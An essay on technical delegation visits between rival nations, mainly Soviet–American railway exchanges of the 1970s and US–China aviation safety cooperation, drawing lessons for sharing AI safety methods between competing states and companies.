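# Technical delegation visits between rival nations as a precedent for AI safety exchange

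## What a technical delegation visit is and why rivals allow one

From 24 August to 1 September 1975, four American railway specialists toured eight facilities in the Soviet Union to learn how its railways found flaws in their rails. Becker (1977), in *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Rail Inspection Information Exchange*, reported that the hosts explained and demonstrated their current practice, but left little time for questions and said they could not arrange a meeting with the developers of a newer inspection method.

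On a technical delegation visit, engineers, scientists or regulators go by invitation to a foreign counterpart's facilities to see how the work is done and talk with the staff. Rival states have arranged such visits to railways, aircraft plants, reactors, spacecraft and weapons laboratories. Some visitors came for safety knowledge, which makes accidents, unauthorised use or loss of control less likely. Many also hoped for capability knowledge, which makes a technology more powerful, cheaper or more reliable for any purpose, including hostile ones. This history is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because competing governments and companies have to decide how much to tell one another about keeping it safe. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, cites a Cold War precedent in which the United States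 shared the technology of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

### Inspection, espionage and diplomacy

Inspectors have a right to check compliance, while a technical delegation sees only what its host agrees to show. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which member states may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may examine the aircraft first, but it accepted the flights when it joined the treaty. If a host refuses a delegation access to a site, the visitors can do little beyond protesting or refusing similar access in their own country.

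Delegation visits are harder to distinguish from espionage. The difference is the host's consent, not the visitor's motives, since an invited guest can still collect intelligence. According to a declassified CIA document, the head of the agency's Contact Division saw private Soviet invitations to American scientists as a unique chance to gather intelligence, and asked for a government policy statement so that the travellers would not come home under suspicion. President Eisenhower approved an East–West exchanges programme in June 1956. Coriden, a member of the intelligence staff that dealt with these exchanges, wrote in *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits* that the aim was to get as much intelligence as national policy would allow. Even if a delegate cares only about rail cracks, somebody else may read the trip report for intelligence.

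Diplomats can settle many matters without engineers present. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither side had to show the other any equipment. A Track II dialogue falls between diplomacy and a technical delegation visit, and in it experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. American and Chinese specialists held one on nuclear security in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that co-hosted the meeting, says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

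### Four forms, from a tour to a long stay

The shallowest kind of delegation visit is a single tour. In 1960 eight American railwaymen toured the Soviet Union, the first such delegation in thirty years, and reported at length on what they saw. Guins (1974), in *Railroad Track Technology in the USSR*, complained that such reports described Soviet practice but generally left readers to work out what an American railway could use.

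A working group that meets repeatedly can do better, since it can use each trip to set the questions for the next. The two governments signed a transport agreement in June 1973 and had a joint working group on railways by January 1974. Six Americans toured Soviet track that July. Guins, who was on the trip, thought it unrealistic to expect specific recommendations from a first visit. Six Soviet track specialists came to the United States in the autumn, and by December the Americans had proposed three narrow topics for small teams in 1975. One was the detection of flaws in rails, which is why Becker's party was in Moscow.

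In a joint experiment, the two sides have to produce a result that both accept, so their engineers must agree on instruments and procedures. The standard Cold War example is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping to advance arms control agreements.

In the deepest form of visit, a specialist works in the host's laboratory for months. Coriden recounts that Soviet negotiators proposed exchanges of three to six months in the late 1950s, but quietly dropped the idea when the Americans named fields other than the ones the Soviet side had picked. The episode suggests that both governments thought a long stay would transfer far more knowledge than a tour, and bargained accordingly.

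Any of the four can be a state-to-state exchange, which governments arrange and lead, or a lab-to-lab exchange, in which technical organisations deal directly with each other, whether or not their governments lead. Most operate on reciprocity, the expectation that each side will open comparable places and information to the other. Reciprocity can also slow exchanges. Becker attributed part of the disappointment of 1975 to the early stage of the programme, when both parties were reluctant to give more information than they received.

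### Why a state may want its rival to be safer

Fallout from a reactor accident crosses borders, and RAND expects the effects of some large AI accidents to do the same. Bucknall and colleagues argue that even rivals have a reason to jointly manage risks that no single state can manage alone.

One side may also mistake the other's accident for an attack. A nuclear weapon that goes off by mistake, or that an officer uses without orders, could start a war that neither government wants. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use, lowers that danger for both sides. Bucknall and colleagues say that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and that this was possible partly because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

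An accident can also discredit a whole industry, including firms that had nothing to do with it. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989. WANO explains in its history that they did so because an event at one plant affected every plant, and WANO (2026) said much the same in its statement for the accident's fortieth anniversary. Airships are the extreme case. Landymore, writing for the news site Futurism, quotes the Oxford AI professor Michael Wooldridge as saying that the Hindenburg disaster of 1937 made the airship a dead technology and that AI runs a similar risk. The fear of being discredited by another's accident applies more directly to companies than to states, since a government can welcome the collapse of a foreign industry if its own survives. With nuclear power and airships,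 however, a government could not count on that, because the public did not distinguish much between makers.

Two other motives are more practical. First, the side with the better technology may still learn something. RAND notes that in early 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some reporting of incidents, which American policymakers were still discussing. Second, contact now may make help possible later. RAND attributes part of the success with the Soviet Union over PALs to earlier dealings between American and Soviet experts, and thinks that the lack of such dealings hampered similar efforts with China and Pakistan.

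### Why it may refuse

The obvious objection to these visits is that the host may lose secrets. American intelligence officers debated this in a CIA journal. Amos Wylie argued that Soviet scientists came to the United States with a prearranged plan for collecting what their state needed. McGrath, in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, replied that the country was giving up a slight scientific advantage for broader aims. A common counter-argument is that a capable rival will soon discover most of the secrets by itself. RAND accepts this for Chinese AI research but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The value of a secret therefore depends on how fast the field moves, and AI models advance much faster than rail carts.

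A host may also fear showing its weaknesses. Coriden observed that the Soviet authorities would not open their trouble spots even to get visits they badly wanted, and that negotiations over an itinerary could last six months. But each refusal showed the Americans where the Soviet side was sensitive.

Hosting a visit also carries political risk at home. Some scientists returning from Moscow in the 1950s feared for their reputations, and a minister who invites an enemy's engineers has more to lose than they did.

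The last reason is that a safer rival may take more risks. American policymakers decided against giving PALs to Pakistan partly because they expected that firmer control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. RAND applies the same reasoning to AI, where better "seatbelts and brakes" might let a competitor drive faster. Suppose a lock halves the chance of an accident for each weapon on alert. If the owner then doubles the number on alert, the expected number of accidents stays the same; if the owner triples it, the expected number rises by half. The argument depends on a guess about how the rival will respond, and if applied to every safety device, it would count against sharing any of them. Still, a donor cannot assume that making a rival's technology safer will reduce the overall danger.

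### What a description can carry, and what it cannot

Whether a state can help a rival without arming it depends a good deal on how it shares the knowledge. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding's article on sharing nuclear safety technology, illustrates this with cars. One carmaker can describe the idea of a seat belt to another in a few sentences, and the second can then build one without learning anything about the first's engine. Automatic braking is harder to explain because the car must detect an obstacle, judge whether it is real and brake at the right moment. To pass that on, engineers from the two firms would have to talk at length about sensors, software and test results.

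The braking system involves two separate difficulties. The first is tacit knowledge, know-how that people pick up by working together and can't get from documents. The second is the capability externality, a gain in capability as a side effect of a safety method. For example, a firm that learns how to make a car recognise a pedestrian also learns part of how to make it drive itself.

The sociologist Harry Collins closely followed a case of the first difficulty. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could ring for an extraordinarily long time. Their measurements of this property, called the quality factor, reached 400 million, while nobody in the West got beyond about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998 and a Moscow physicist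 then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Moscow physicist returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week the Glasgow apparatus passed 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian physicist present. Much of the skill lay in hanging the crystal so that the support absorbed no energy, and in a summary of the paper Collins mentions a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease.

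Collins lists several reasons why published papers had not been enough. Experimenters keep some tricks to themselves, or a journal has no room for them. The two sides may attend to different variables, so one does not think to explain and the other does not know what to ask. Some things have to be pointed out or felt in person. A skilled experimenter may also do something important out of habit, which a visitor copies without either of them noticing. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge explains part of the twenty-year delay, and the Cold War had kept the two communities apart in other ways. Coriden had noticed a similar pattern four decades earlier among Soviet visitors, who took home Western methods they should already have known, given how thoroughly Soviet scientists read Western literature.

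After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow visitors were convinced that the Russian results were sound, although they had not seen a single high reading. They stayed convinced even when their colleague wrote to say that the crystal he had left with them was worse than he had told them. They turned out to be right, but Collins remarks that cheating would have been very easy, for instance with a false time-scale on the chart, and a dishonest host could have won the same confidence. In a staged visit, the host exploits this trust by arranging the route, equipment or performance to mislead the visitors.

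### Frontier AI and its safety methods

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and an AI company here means a firm that develops them. These models answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves, and their developers do not fully understand how they work. Developers use several methods to keep them safe. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse such requests or use filters to block them. In monitoring, people or other programs watch the model as it works and step in if it goes wrong. Security protects the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Incident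 reporting collects failures so that others can avoid them, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that the existing public databases depend on news articles and so miss whatever companies keep to themselves.

Some of these methods can be shared with little risk, while others could also help a rival build more capable models. A company gives away very little by sharing a form for reporting incidents. Sharing a test of a model's hacking skill is riskier because, as RAND warns, a developer could also use the test to train a model to hack. The best-known example of safety work improving capabilities is training on human ratings, in which people score a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers value the technique for safety, but it also made models considerably more useful.

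### Five questions for every visit

Cordial toasts and a signed protocol are poor evidence that a visit made anyone safer. To judge one, it helps to ask five things.

1. **Who chose the people and the route?** Coriden tells of a Soviet scientist who answered a summons to Moscow without so much as a toothbrush, and learnt there that three weeks in the United States would begin the next morning. A delegate whom the state picks in this way may be an excellent engineer, but somebody else has decided what he is to look for.
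2. **What safety knowledge crossed?** This means the particular method, design or habit that one side had afterwards and had lacked before, as distinct from goodwill and from capability knowledge.
3. **Did anyone adopt it?** Becker's party learnt in detail how Soviet crews inspected rails with pushcarts, and judged the practice far too expensive for American railways.
4. **What did the host hide, and how did it come out?** Some concealment surfaces through defectors, archives or a later accident. Some presumably never does, so the known cases understate it.
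5. **What did the host lose?** The loss may be a secret, a commercial lead or a reputation, and it may show only years later, in what the rival builds.

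## Railways: American engineers in the Soviet Union, 1960 to 1977

Eight American railwaymen toured the Soviet Union in June 1960 under a general exchange agreement the two governments had made in November 1959. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, organised the trip at the State Department's request. The visitors saw track, repair shops, freight yards and trains at work, but Guins points out that tours of this kind were isolated events.

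A more lasting arrangement grew out of President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972, when the two countries signed an agreement on science and technology. A transport agreement followed in 1973 and provided for conferences, joint research, and exchanges of specialists and documents. The committee that ran it set up a working group for each kind of transport. The railway group began with four subjects: building and maintaining track, carrying perishable food, electrification, and research of interest to both sides.

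### The track team of 1974

W. B. O'Sullivan of the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) led the six-man track team. The other members were senior men from three large railways, an engineering professor from Princeton, and Guins, an FRA consultant. They visited Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev, Krasnyi Liman and Donetsk over twelve days from 30 June.

At Shcherbinka, outside Moscow, the American engineers rode around the test track where Soviet engineers had been testing railway equipment since 1932. A 9,000-ton train circled it for 12 or 13 hours a day to wear out experimental rails. A rail there could carry up to 1.2 million tons a day, so in three or four months it could carry as much as the busiest main lines carried in a year. Near Kiev the visitors watched a gang renew a line during a four-hour gap between trains. A crane lifted out the old track in complete panels, a machine cleaned the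 stones underneath, and a second crane laid new panels. The hosts said that they could replace 1.5 km of track this way in the four hours.

The team visited the rail-welding plant at Krasnyi Liman on a Saturday, when it was normally closed. A skeleton crew had come in only to demonstrate the work. The demonstration was openly staged, and it could show how the machines worked but not how much the plant usually produced. Some of the Americans had wanted individual talks with specialists instead of group tours, but by the end they all agreed that seeing the work on site had settled points that would have been hard to resolve in an office.

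Guins recommended more small delegations, with members from equipment suppliers and research institutes. He thought Soviet experience with rail, defect inspection and track analysis might be useful in America once Americans understood it better. The hosts told him that their railways carried half the world's rail freight on a tenth of the world's track, which explains why they worked so hard to keep lines open.

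### Finding a crack before the rail breaks

The 1975 inspection team had a narrower subject. Its leader was H. L. Ceccon of the Transportation Systems Center, a government research centre. The other members were Becker of the Battelle research laboratory, D. E. Bray of the University of Oklahoma, and R. M. Owen of Sperry Rail Service, which inspected rails for American railways. The team visited Moscow, Leningrad, Kishinyev and a welding plant in southern Ukraine.

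A rail has a flat base, a thin upright web and a thick head on which the wheels run. Cracks can start inside the head, where an inspector walking the track can't see them. Each passing wheel strains the steel and extends the crack a little, until the rail breaks, possibly under a train.

Ultrasonic testing uses echoes to find such cracks. A film of water carries pulses of very high-pitched sound from a probe down into the rail. If the rail is intact, an echo comes back from the bottom. A horizontal crack blocks the pulse, so the bottom echo disappears.

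An upright crack across the rail is edge-on to this beam and hardly affects it, so Soviet instruments sent a second beam into the head at 60 degrees from the vertical, turned 30 degrees towards the inner side, where one common type of crack grows. The sound bounced off the underside of the head, then off the crack and back to the probe. American instruments used a 70-degree beam, which Becker considered better for cracks near the middle of the head.

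Bolt holes complicate the test because they block the sound too. The newest Soviet pushcart therefore used two vertical beams set slightly further apart than the width of a hole, so that an intact hole could not block both at once. If a crack ran out of the hole and both beams were blocked, the cart sounded an alarm.

Magnetic testing needs no water. The Soviet magnetic cart carried a magnet just above the rail, and its coils detected where a crack near the surface disturbed the magnetic field. A larger version, in a railway car, moved a powerful electromagnet fast enough to induce electric currents in the steel, and a coil detected where a crack disturbed them. But this method normally reached only 4 mm below the surface, and wheel burns left similar traces. When the Americans looked at sample recordings, they could readily tell only one crack from surface damage, and it covered half the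 rail head.

The two countries used these methods very differently, as Becker's figures show.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Pushcarts, with fast inspection cars as a check | Slower inspection cars |
| Speed | Carts 6 to 8 km a day; cars up to 100 km/h | 11 to 21 km/h |
| Frequency | Carts three or four times a month; cars about once a month | Three times a year on about 16,000 km of track; once or twice a year elsewhere |
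| When a car finds a defect | It keeps going, and staff check the spot later by hand | It stops, and the crew check at once |
| Estimated yearly cost per mile | 108 to 144 hours of labour for the carts alone | About $150 |

The Americans understood the Soviet system well enough, but labour and the number of defects it would find were both obstacles to copying it. Sperry's cars found an average of 0.66 defects per mile at each inspection. A Soviet ultrasonic car covered about 180 miles a day, and at the American rate it would have found about 120 defects. American railways could not replace rail that quickly, and they would have had to slow their trains wherever a known defect remained.

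### What the inspection team could check, and what it missed

The hosts said their best ultrasonic equipment would find upright cracks larger than 12 mm with more than 95% confidence. The Americans asked several times whether the slanted beam would miss cracks in the middle of the rail head. The hosts replied that such cracks did not occur in their hardened rail, but in other conversations they claimed to detect them consistently. Becker had serious reservations about that claim.

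A demonstration at Shcherbinka was more convincing. The hosts clamped a portable instrument to a defective rail, mapped the crack with ultrasound and predicted that its top lay 8 mm below the surface. When they broke the rail open, the depth was 7.5 mm. The hosts had supplied the rail, so they could have known the depth beforehand. Still, the visitors saw the rail broken open to check the prediction, whereas the Glasgow physicists in Moscow never saw the high reading they had come for. Becker wrote that nobody in the United States had such an instrument and that it would greatly help research on how cracks grow.

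The hosts also admitted that they could not get enough of their newest cart, and the engineer in charge of testing research complained that industries such as aerospace got first choice of the best electronic components.

The Americans most wanted to discuss electromagnetic acoustic testing, in which a magnet and a coil create the sound inside the rail. The method needs no water and works on dirty rail. On the first day the hosts promised to cover it, but explained that its developers, at an institute in Kishinyev, did not answer to the Ministry of Railroads. The party then flew to Kishinyev to see the railway there, but did not meet the developers. Becker, the last to leave Moscow, asked for a specialist on his final day and learnt that nobody was available.

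He put together an account of the method from translated Soviet articles, one of which had described trials on a modified inspection car in 1971. Since so much was already in print, secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The division between ministries may have mattered as much, though the institute could also have had newer work to protect. Becker advised future delegations to raise this problem in the negotiations, settle the agenda well before leaving, visit no more than two areas a week and bring an American interpreter.

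### The track and metallurgy delegation of 1976

The seven-member delegation that visited from 14 to 25 June 1976 had slightly more success with other ministries. R. M. McCafferty of the FRA led the group of railway managers, researchers and metallurgists to Moscow, Leningrad, Bryansk and Kiev. Beck (1977), a railway's chief engineer, reported on the trip in *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Track and Rail Metallurgy Information Exchange*. He calls it a "first" that the hosts arranged a meeting with the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy to discuss how it made rails. But they could not arrange a visit to a rail or axle mill, which the metallurgists had particularly wanted.

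In Moscow, Soviet engineers buckled a track for the visitors in pouring rain. Long welded rails can't expand freely on a hot day, and the pressure may force the track sideways and derail a train. In severe cold they try to shrink and may pull their welds apart. The engineers passed a current of several thousand amperes through the rails to heat them, until the track jumped into an S-shape with a loud bang. They had run more than 300 such tests, and used the results to decide at what temperatures crews could safely fasten down a welded rail:

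highest expected rail temperature − warming that buckles the track ≤ laying temperature ≤ lowest expected rail temperature + cooling that breaks the welds

Suppose a rail's temperature ranges from −30 to 60 °C over the year, and the track buckles if the rail warms by 50 degrees after it is laid, while the welds break if it cools by 70. Crews can then lay the rail at any temperature between 10 and 40 °C. In the harshest parts of Siberia, no laying temperature prevented both buckling and broken welds, so crews had to reset the tension in the rails every spring and autumn. Beck collected details of the test site in case the Americans built one of their own.

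The delegation also received Soviet rail defect statistics for 1974. Cracks and breaks across the head made up 47.1% of the defects in ordinary rail and 34.4% of those in heat-treated rail. These are shares of all defects, so they do not show how many rails broke under trains. The Americans had no comparable figures to offer because their engineering association had stopped collecting them several years earlier.

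Beck saw no track workers wearing safety equipment, and says their safety record is not known. His main advice to later delegations, much the same as the previous year's, was to choose fewer subjects and get firm assurances about each, including the sites. He also thought the crack-mapping instrument and a plant for reconditioning wooden sleepers might be useful in the United States.

### The rolling-stock delegation of 1977

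From 3 to 15 August 1977, seven Americans from government and industry studied passenger and freight cars around Moscow, Kiev, Riga and Leningrad. Their report, *International Railroad Technology Exchange* (Danahy, 1979), describes a repair plant in Kiev that belonged to a different ministry from the railways, so ministry boundaries evidently did not always keep visitors out.

Soviet railways overhauled their freight cars at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. One Leningrad depot took in each of its open-top cars every 12 to 14 months. Workers removed and dismantled the wheel assemblies, checked highly stressed parts for cracks, and overhauled and tested the brakes. This took about 34 hours of labour per car. A plant in Kiev rebuilt cars more thoroughly after their first seven or ten years, depending on the type, and every five years after that. Passenger cars also had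 heat sensors on their bearings that set off an alarm in the attendant's compartment.

The delegation thought American railways should consider the advantages of a similar programme, although it had learnt nothing about the cost. Some American owners of heavily used cars already scheduled maintenance this way, so if other owners later did the same, that alone would not prove Soviet influence.

The visitors learnt very little about accidents. Danahy writes that equipment failures very rarely caused them, but gives no figure. The only derailment damage the visitors saw was on a tank car that the Leningrad depot was using to store supplies. This is weak evidence, since hosts are unlikely to show a delegation wrecked equipment. The three track delegations' findings also contain no totals for accidents or derailments. The Americans could therefore describe how often Soviet crews inspected a rail,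 but could not work out how many accidents the inspections prevented. Soviet freight cars also put at most 24 tons on each axle, against 33 in the United States, which would have reduced damage to the rails regardless of inspections.

### Trials on both sides, and no proven adoption

Soviet visitors came to America for the track specialists' tour in autumn 1974 and for the working group's meeting in Washington in May 1976. In June 1976, Beck found Soviet engineers testing welded rails up to 2,400 metres long, three times the Soviet standard length, and thought recent visits to America might have influenced them. He says more firmly that American experience prompted a trial of welded rail on wooden sleepers, which Soviet standards did not then allow.

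Some Soviet equipment went to the United States. In 1974 an American firm, the Holland Company, was negotiating to distribute a Soviet machine that welded rails in place on the line. The 1976 delegation was disappointed not to see the latest version, but learnt that one was on its way to the United States for trials.

These were experiments, and most concerned the cost of track at least as much as its safety. The track delegations' findings do not show that either country put the other's inspection methods into regular use. The clearest gain was the knowledge the Americans brought home: the design of the two-beam test for bolt holes, the rules for laying welded rail and a working idea of the crack-mapping instrument.

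Both governments could permit these exchanges at little risk. Ultrasonic and magnetic testing were mature methods that both countries already used, and the hosts gave Becker's party 14 books and documents to take home. Sharing better ways to inspect rails revealed little of military value, even though armies depend on railways. Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants, by contrast, could see techniques that were also used for bombers.

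The American and Soviet railways also did not compete for customers. Each carried its own country's freight, so an American railway lost nothing if a Soviet one ran more safely. Equipment makers did have products to sell abroad, but this gave them a reason to welcome foreign engineers, who might recommend a purchase.

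## Aviation: staged tours, factory visits and the United States–China safety programme

In 1938 German officers used an air tour to intimidate a French general, and in the 1970s some Soviet guests at American firms apparently obtained more than their hosts meant to share. American regulators and manufacturers nevertheless spent decades helping China make its airlines safer, and over that time China's accident record went from one of the world's worst to one of its best.

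### A French general in Germany, August 1938

General Joseph Vuillemin, head of the French air force, toured its German counterpart, the Luftwaffe, in August 1938. Although this was a military tour rather than a safety exchange, it shows how a host can mislead an expert.

Germany was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia, France's ally. According to Phillips (2018), the German army publicised its summer manoeuvres so that France and Britain would think it ready to attack. Vuillemin had a long-standing invitation and saw a full display of the Luftwaffe's strength. In Britain, The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) remarked on his friendly reception.

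Chris (2012), a blogger on intelligence history, writes that a new German fighter flew past General Vuillemin's transport plane at startling speed. Popular histories usually identify it as the Heinkel He 100. If they are right, Vuillemin's pilots would never have to fight it. According to HistoryNet, the Luftwaffe turned down the He 100 because it preferred to keep to a single type, the Messerschmitt 109. In any case, a visitor can't work out from one fast aircraft how many the factories are building, which mattered far more to France.

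According to Phillips, Vuillemin warned Paris that the French air force would last little more than a week in a war with Germany. But he was already pessimistic before his German tour. French factories were building only about 40 military aircraft a month in early 1938, according to the aviation website MILAVIA, which also describes him giving a bleak forecast on a visit to London that year. He was due in London on 29 May, according to a newspaper report from the previous day, Papers Past's *British-French Air Staff Talks*, so he probably held this view nearly three months before the German tour, and his hosts only had to confirm it. He was well qualified to judge the aircraft in front of him, but his expertise did not help him with what he wasn't shown. An expert watching a polished demonstration at an AI company would have the same difficulty.

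### Soviet visitors at Boeing

The thaw of 1972 that led to the railway exchanges also brought Soviet delegations to American firms and laboratories. The best-known account of these visits is *Duping the Soviets*, published in a CIA journal in 1996 by Gus Weiss, who had worked on technology policy in the Nixon administration. Weiss says that Line X, the branch of the KGB that collected foreign technology, filled the delegations with its own people. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. On a visit to Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. These could have shown which alloys Boeing was using.

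The shoe story is plausible but poorly attested. Weiss is the only source for it, and he gives it one sentence, with no date, name or source. He also concedes that officials who suspected a Soviet collection plan in the early 1970s had only anecdotal evidence. Proof of the plan came in 1981, when a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents, which Weiss later read. The documents may have mentioned the Boeing visit, but Weiss does not say that they did. Later writers, such as Oleson (2024), cite Weiss on Line X, so their retellings add little evidence. Weiss had also argued inside the government that the threat was serious, and the anecdote supported his argument.

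In another of his examples, the heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. The tactic was legal. He also describes a 1973 Soviet offer to buy 50 Lockheed transport aircraft if the company would build and equip an "aircraft city" in the Soviet Union. The Soviet negotiators made Boeing a similar offer, hoping to extract technical data from both firms as they competed.

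Weiss mentions no safety knowledge passing in either direction. The Soviet side's methods eventually harmed it, because the CIA used Vetrov's documents to learn what Line X wanted and then let it obtain defective computer chips, turbines and other items.

### Chinese airlines in the early 1990s

In the second half of 1992, five crashes in China killed 310 people, just over a fifth of the world's deaths in civilian air crashes. The Los Angeles Times article *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993) reported that official Chinese newspapers blamed lax procedures and attacked the country's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), in unusually blunt terms.

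In June 1994, a Russian-built Tupolev crashed minutes after leaving Xian, killing all 160 people aboard. The authorities first blamed an engine explosion. Six months later, they charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot, according to *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007). Days before the crash, the CAAC's new head had approved disclosing scores of near-accidents, in which pilots had shut down engines in mid-flight, scraped wingtips on landing and run off the ends of runways.

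By then, American regulators had been working with the CAAC for more than ten years. In 1982 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave a Chinese delegation a five-week course on how it decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly. *Celebrating a History of Excellence*, by the FAA's historian (Kraus, 2010), describes what followed. A 1986 agreement provided for exchanges of staff and technical information, and for FAA inspection of American-designed airliners being built in Shanghai. Between 1987 and 1991 the CAAC stopped running airlines day to day and became mainly a regulator, on the FAA's model. The number of new airlines then grew to 40 by 1994.

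China's worst years came after a decade of courses and visits. It had copied the structure of the American system, but its regulator could not yet make 40 airlines follow the rules.

### What the Americans taught, and why

Barely a week after the Xian crash, Boeing began offering free safety-management courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff. It also gave Chinese pilots free time on flight simulators. Its executives worried that more Chinese accidents would hurt sales. Boeing says it has given free training to about 100,000 Chinese aviation professionals since 1993, though that figure doesn't measure what they learnt.

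Boeing, and later the FAA, also helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. Chet Ekstrand, a Boeing safety expert on the project, told Pasztor that his team argued for solutions, then gave Chinese officials time to weigh the alternatives and reach their own conclusions. He was amazed at how frankly the officials revealed their shortcomings to outsiders. They had a strong reason to cooperate, since the FAA was stepping up its assessments of foreign airlines and a bad result might have led Washington to restrict Chinese flights. In March 1997 the FAA and the CAAC finished a joint review, which found that the CAAC met international standards for safety oversight but would need more resources to keep up with growth.

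The crashes continued, however. In April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 flew into a hillside near Busan in South Korea, killing 129 people. The crew had prepared badly for the approach, and the captain kept descending after losing sight of the runway. A few weeks later another airliner crashed off Dalian, killing 112 people. Investigators concluded that a passenger had set it on fire. The government then put Yang Yuanyuan, a veteran airline pilot, in charge of the CAAC and told him to show that China could meet world standards.

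Yang negotiated a broader arrangement with the United States, the Aviation Cooperation Program, which began in April 2004. It brought together two American government agencies (the FAA and a trade promotion agency) and companies including Boeing, General Electric, Honeywell and United Airlines. By 2010 it had 42 industry members. The trade agency's grants up to 2006 totalled about $3.5 million, far less than the price of one airliner.

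Much of this money paid for a management course. Thirty-five Chinese executives took part in the first one, and participants in the 2007 course spent two weeks in China and twelve in the United States. Pasztor writes that participants spent some of their time in the United States at airlines and manufacturers. These placements gave visitors far more time to see how people worked than the twelve-day railway tour of 1974. FAA staff also helped the Chinese improve inspection procedures and the design of air traffic control. The two regulators named safety data as a subject for cooperation in 2004, but Kraus describes no joint programme for analysing data from routine flights.

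One safety device certainly did spread from the United States to China. Some American airports have a bed of crushable material beyond the end of the runway to stop aircraft that overrun it. China was the first country outside the United States to install one, FAA head Randy Babbitt said in a 2010 speech reproduced in State Aviation Journal's *Cooperation Makes Win-Win*. The Chinese installation is at Jiuzhaigou, a mountain airport in the west of the country.

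The Americans also learned from China. In the summer of 2007 Marion Blakey, then head of the FAA, flew to Jiuzhaigou with Yang to see how China used satellite navigation at difficult airports. Her hosts had chosen the route, as Vuillemin's had, but the gust that hit the Boeing 757 on its final approach was unplanned. With lightning off the left wing, the pilots broke off the landing and came in from the other direction. Yang looked eager to take the controls, but told Blakey afterwards that his own agency allowed only a few specially trained pilots to land there.

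The United States gave away some commercial advantage. From March 2007, FAA engineers in Shanghai and Beijing coached Chinese officials who were certifying the ARJ-21, a Chinese regional jet. A country that can convince others that its aircraft are safe can also sell them, so safety knowledge was also capability knowledge in this case. Babbitt noted in 2010 that the jet's maker planned to build larger aircraft, which would bring it closer to Boeing's market. American officials thought the exchange was worthwhile. When the Aviation Cooperation Program began, one said it would promote American technology and product standards in China as well as safety.

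A legal dispute nearly ended the arrangement. From 2008 the American government required any country that received FAA technical help to cover legal claims arising from it. The Chinese ministries were slow to respond, and in July 2009 the FAA cancelled a management course. After ten months of letters, visits and a presidential summit, the two sides signed a document on temporary staff assignments in May 2010, which included agreed wording on legal claims.

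### How much of the improvement came from outside?

By 2007 Boeing calculated that the accident rate of Chinese airlines had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s. After a regional jet crashed in Inner Mongolia in November 2004, Chinese airlines flew more than 8.5 million hours without losing another jetliner. The International Air Transport Association (IATA 2007), the airlines' trade body, noted that China had no accidents in 2006.

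Pasztor called this the best record in the world over those three years, but fatal crashes are so rare that a single crash would have changed the ranking. If crashes happen at random, 8.5 million hours without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one per 2.8 million hours. The tenfold improvement is better evidence because it covers a longer period and more accidents. The good record also lasted, and IATA (2015) still called it exemplary.

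China borrowed its aviation regulator's structure, much of its rulebook and a good deal of its training from abroad, so foreign help clearly shaped the rules Chinese airlines were supposed to follow. It explains less well why the airlines began to obey them. At crucial points the CAAC threatened to halt deliveries of new aircraft until it was confident that airline managers took safety seriously. Yang limited the number of new airlines, and the agency required pilots to have more experience before they could carry passengers or become captains. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) pointed out that Yang controlled the industry's economics as well as its safety, so he could slow its growth directly. Even so, the fleet doubled between 1996 and 2006, to 1,039 aircraft.

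Ding, who has studied the same puzzle, told Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds his research, that most people would expect a fast-developing country without a free press to manage dangerous technology badly. He cited the reporting of mistakes as an example of what China did differently. In the United States, rules protect pilots and technicians who report that something has gone wrong. Chinese staff feared punishment for reporting, and according to Ding's early interviews, the authorities responded by punishing silence more severely. China had therefore adopted the aim of the American system but achieved it by nearly the opposite method, which American delegations probably did not recommend.

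Ding also gives much of the credit to international industry associations. Like nuclear operators, airlines suffer for one another's accidents, so the better ones have a reason to help the worst. The associations let companies compare their safety data in private and put pressure on the laggards without alarming the public. China's agreement to let IATA's specialists audit all its airlines after the 2004 crash is consistent with this account. But Ding acknowledges that the associations' secrecy makes their influence hard to study.

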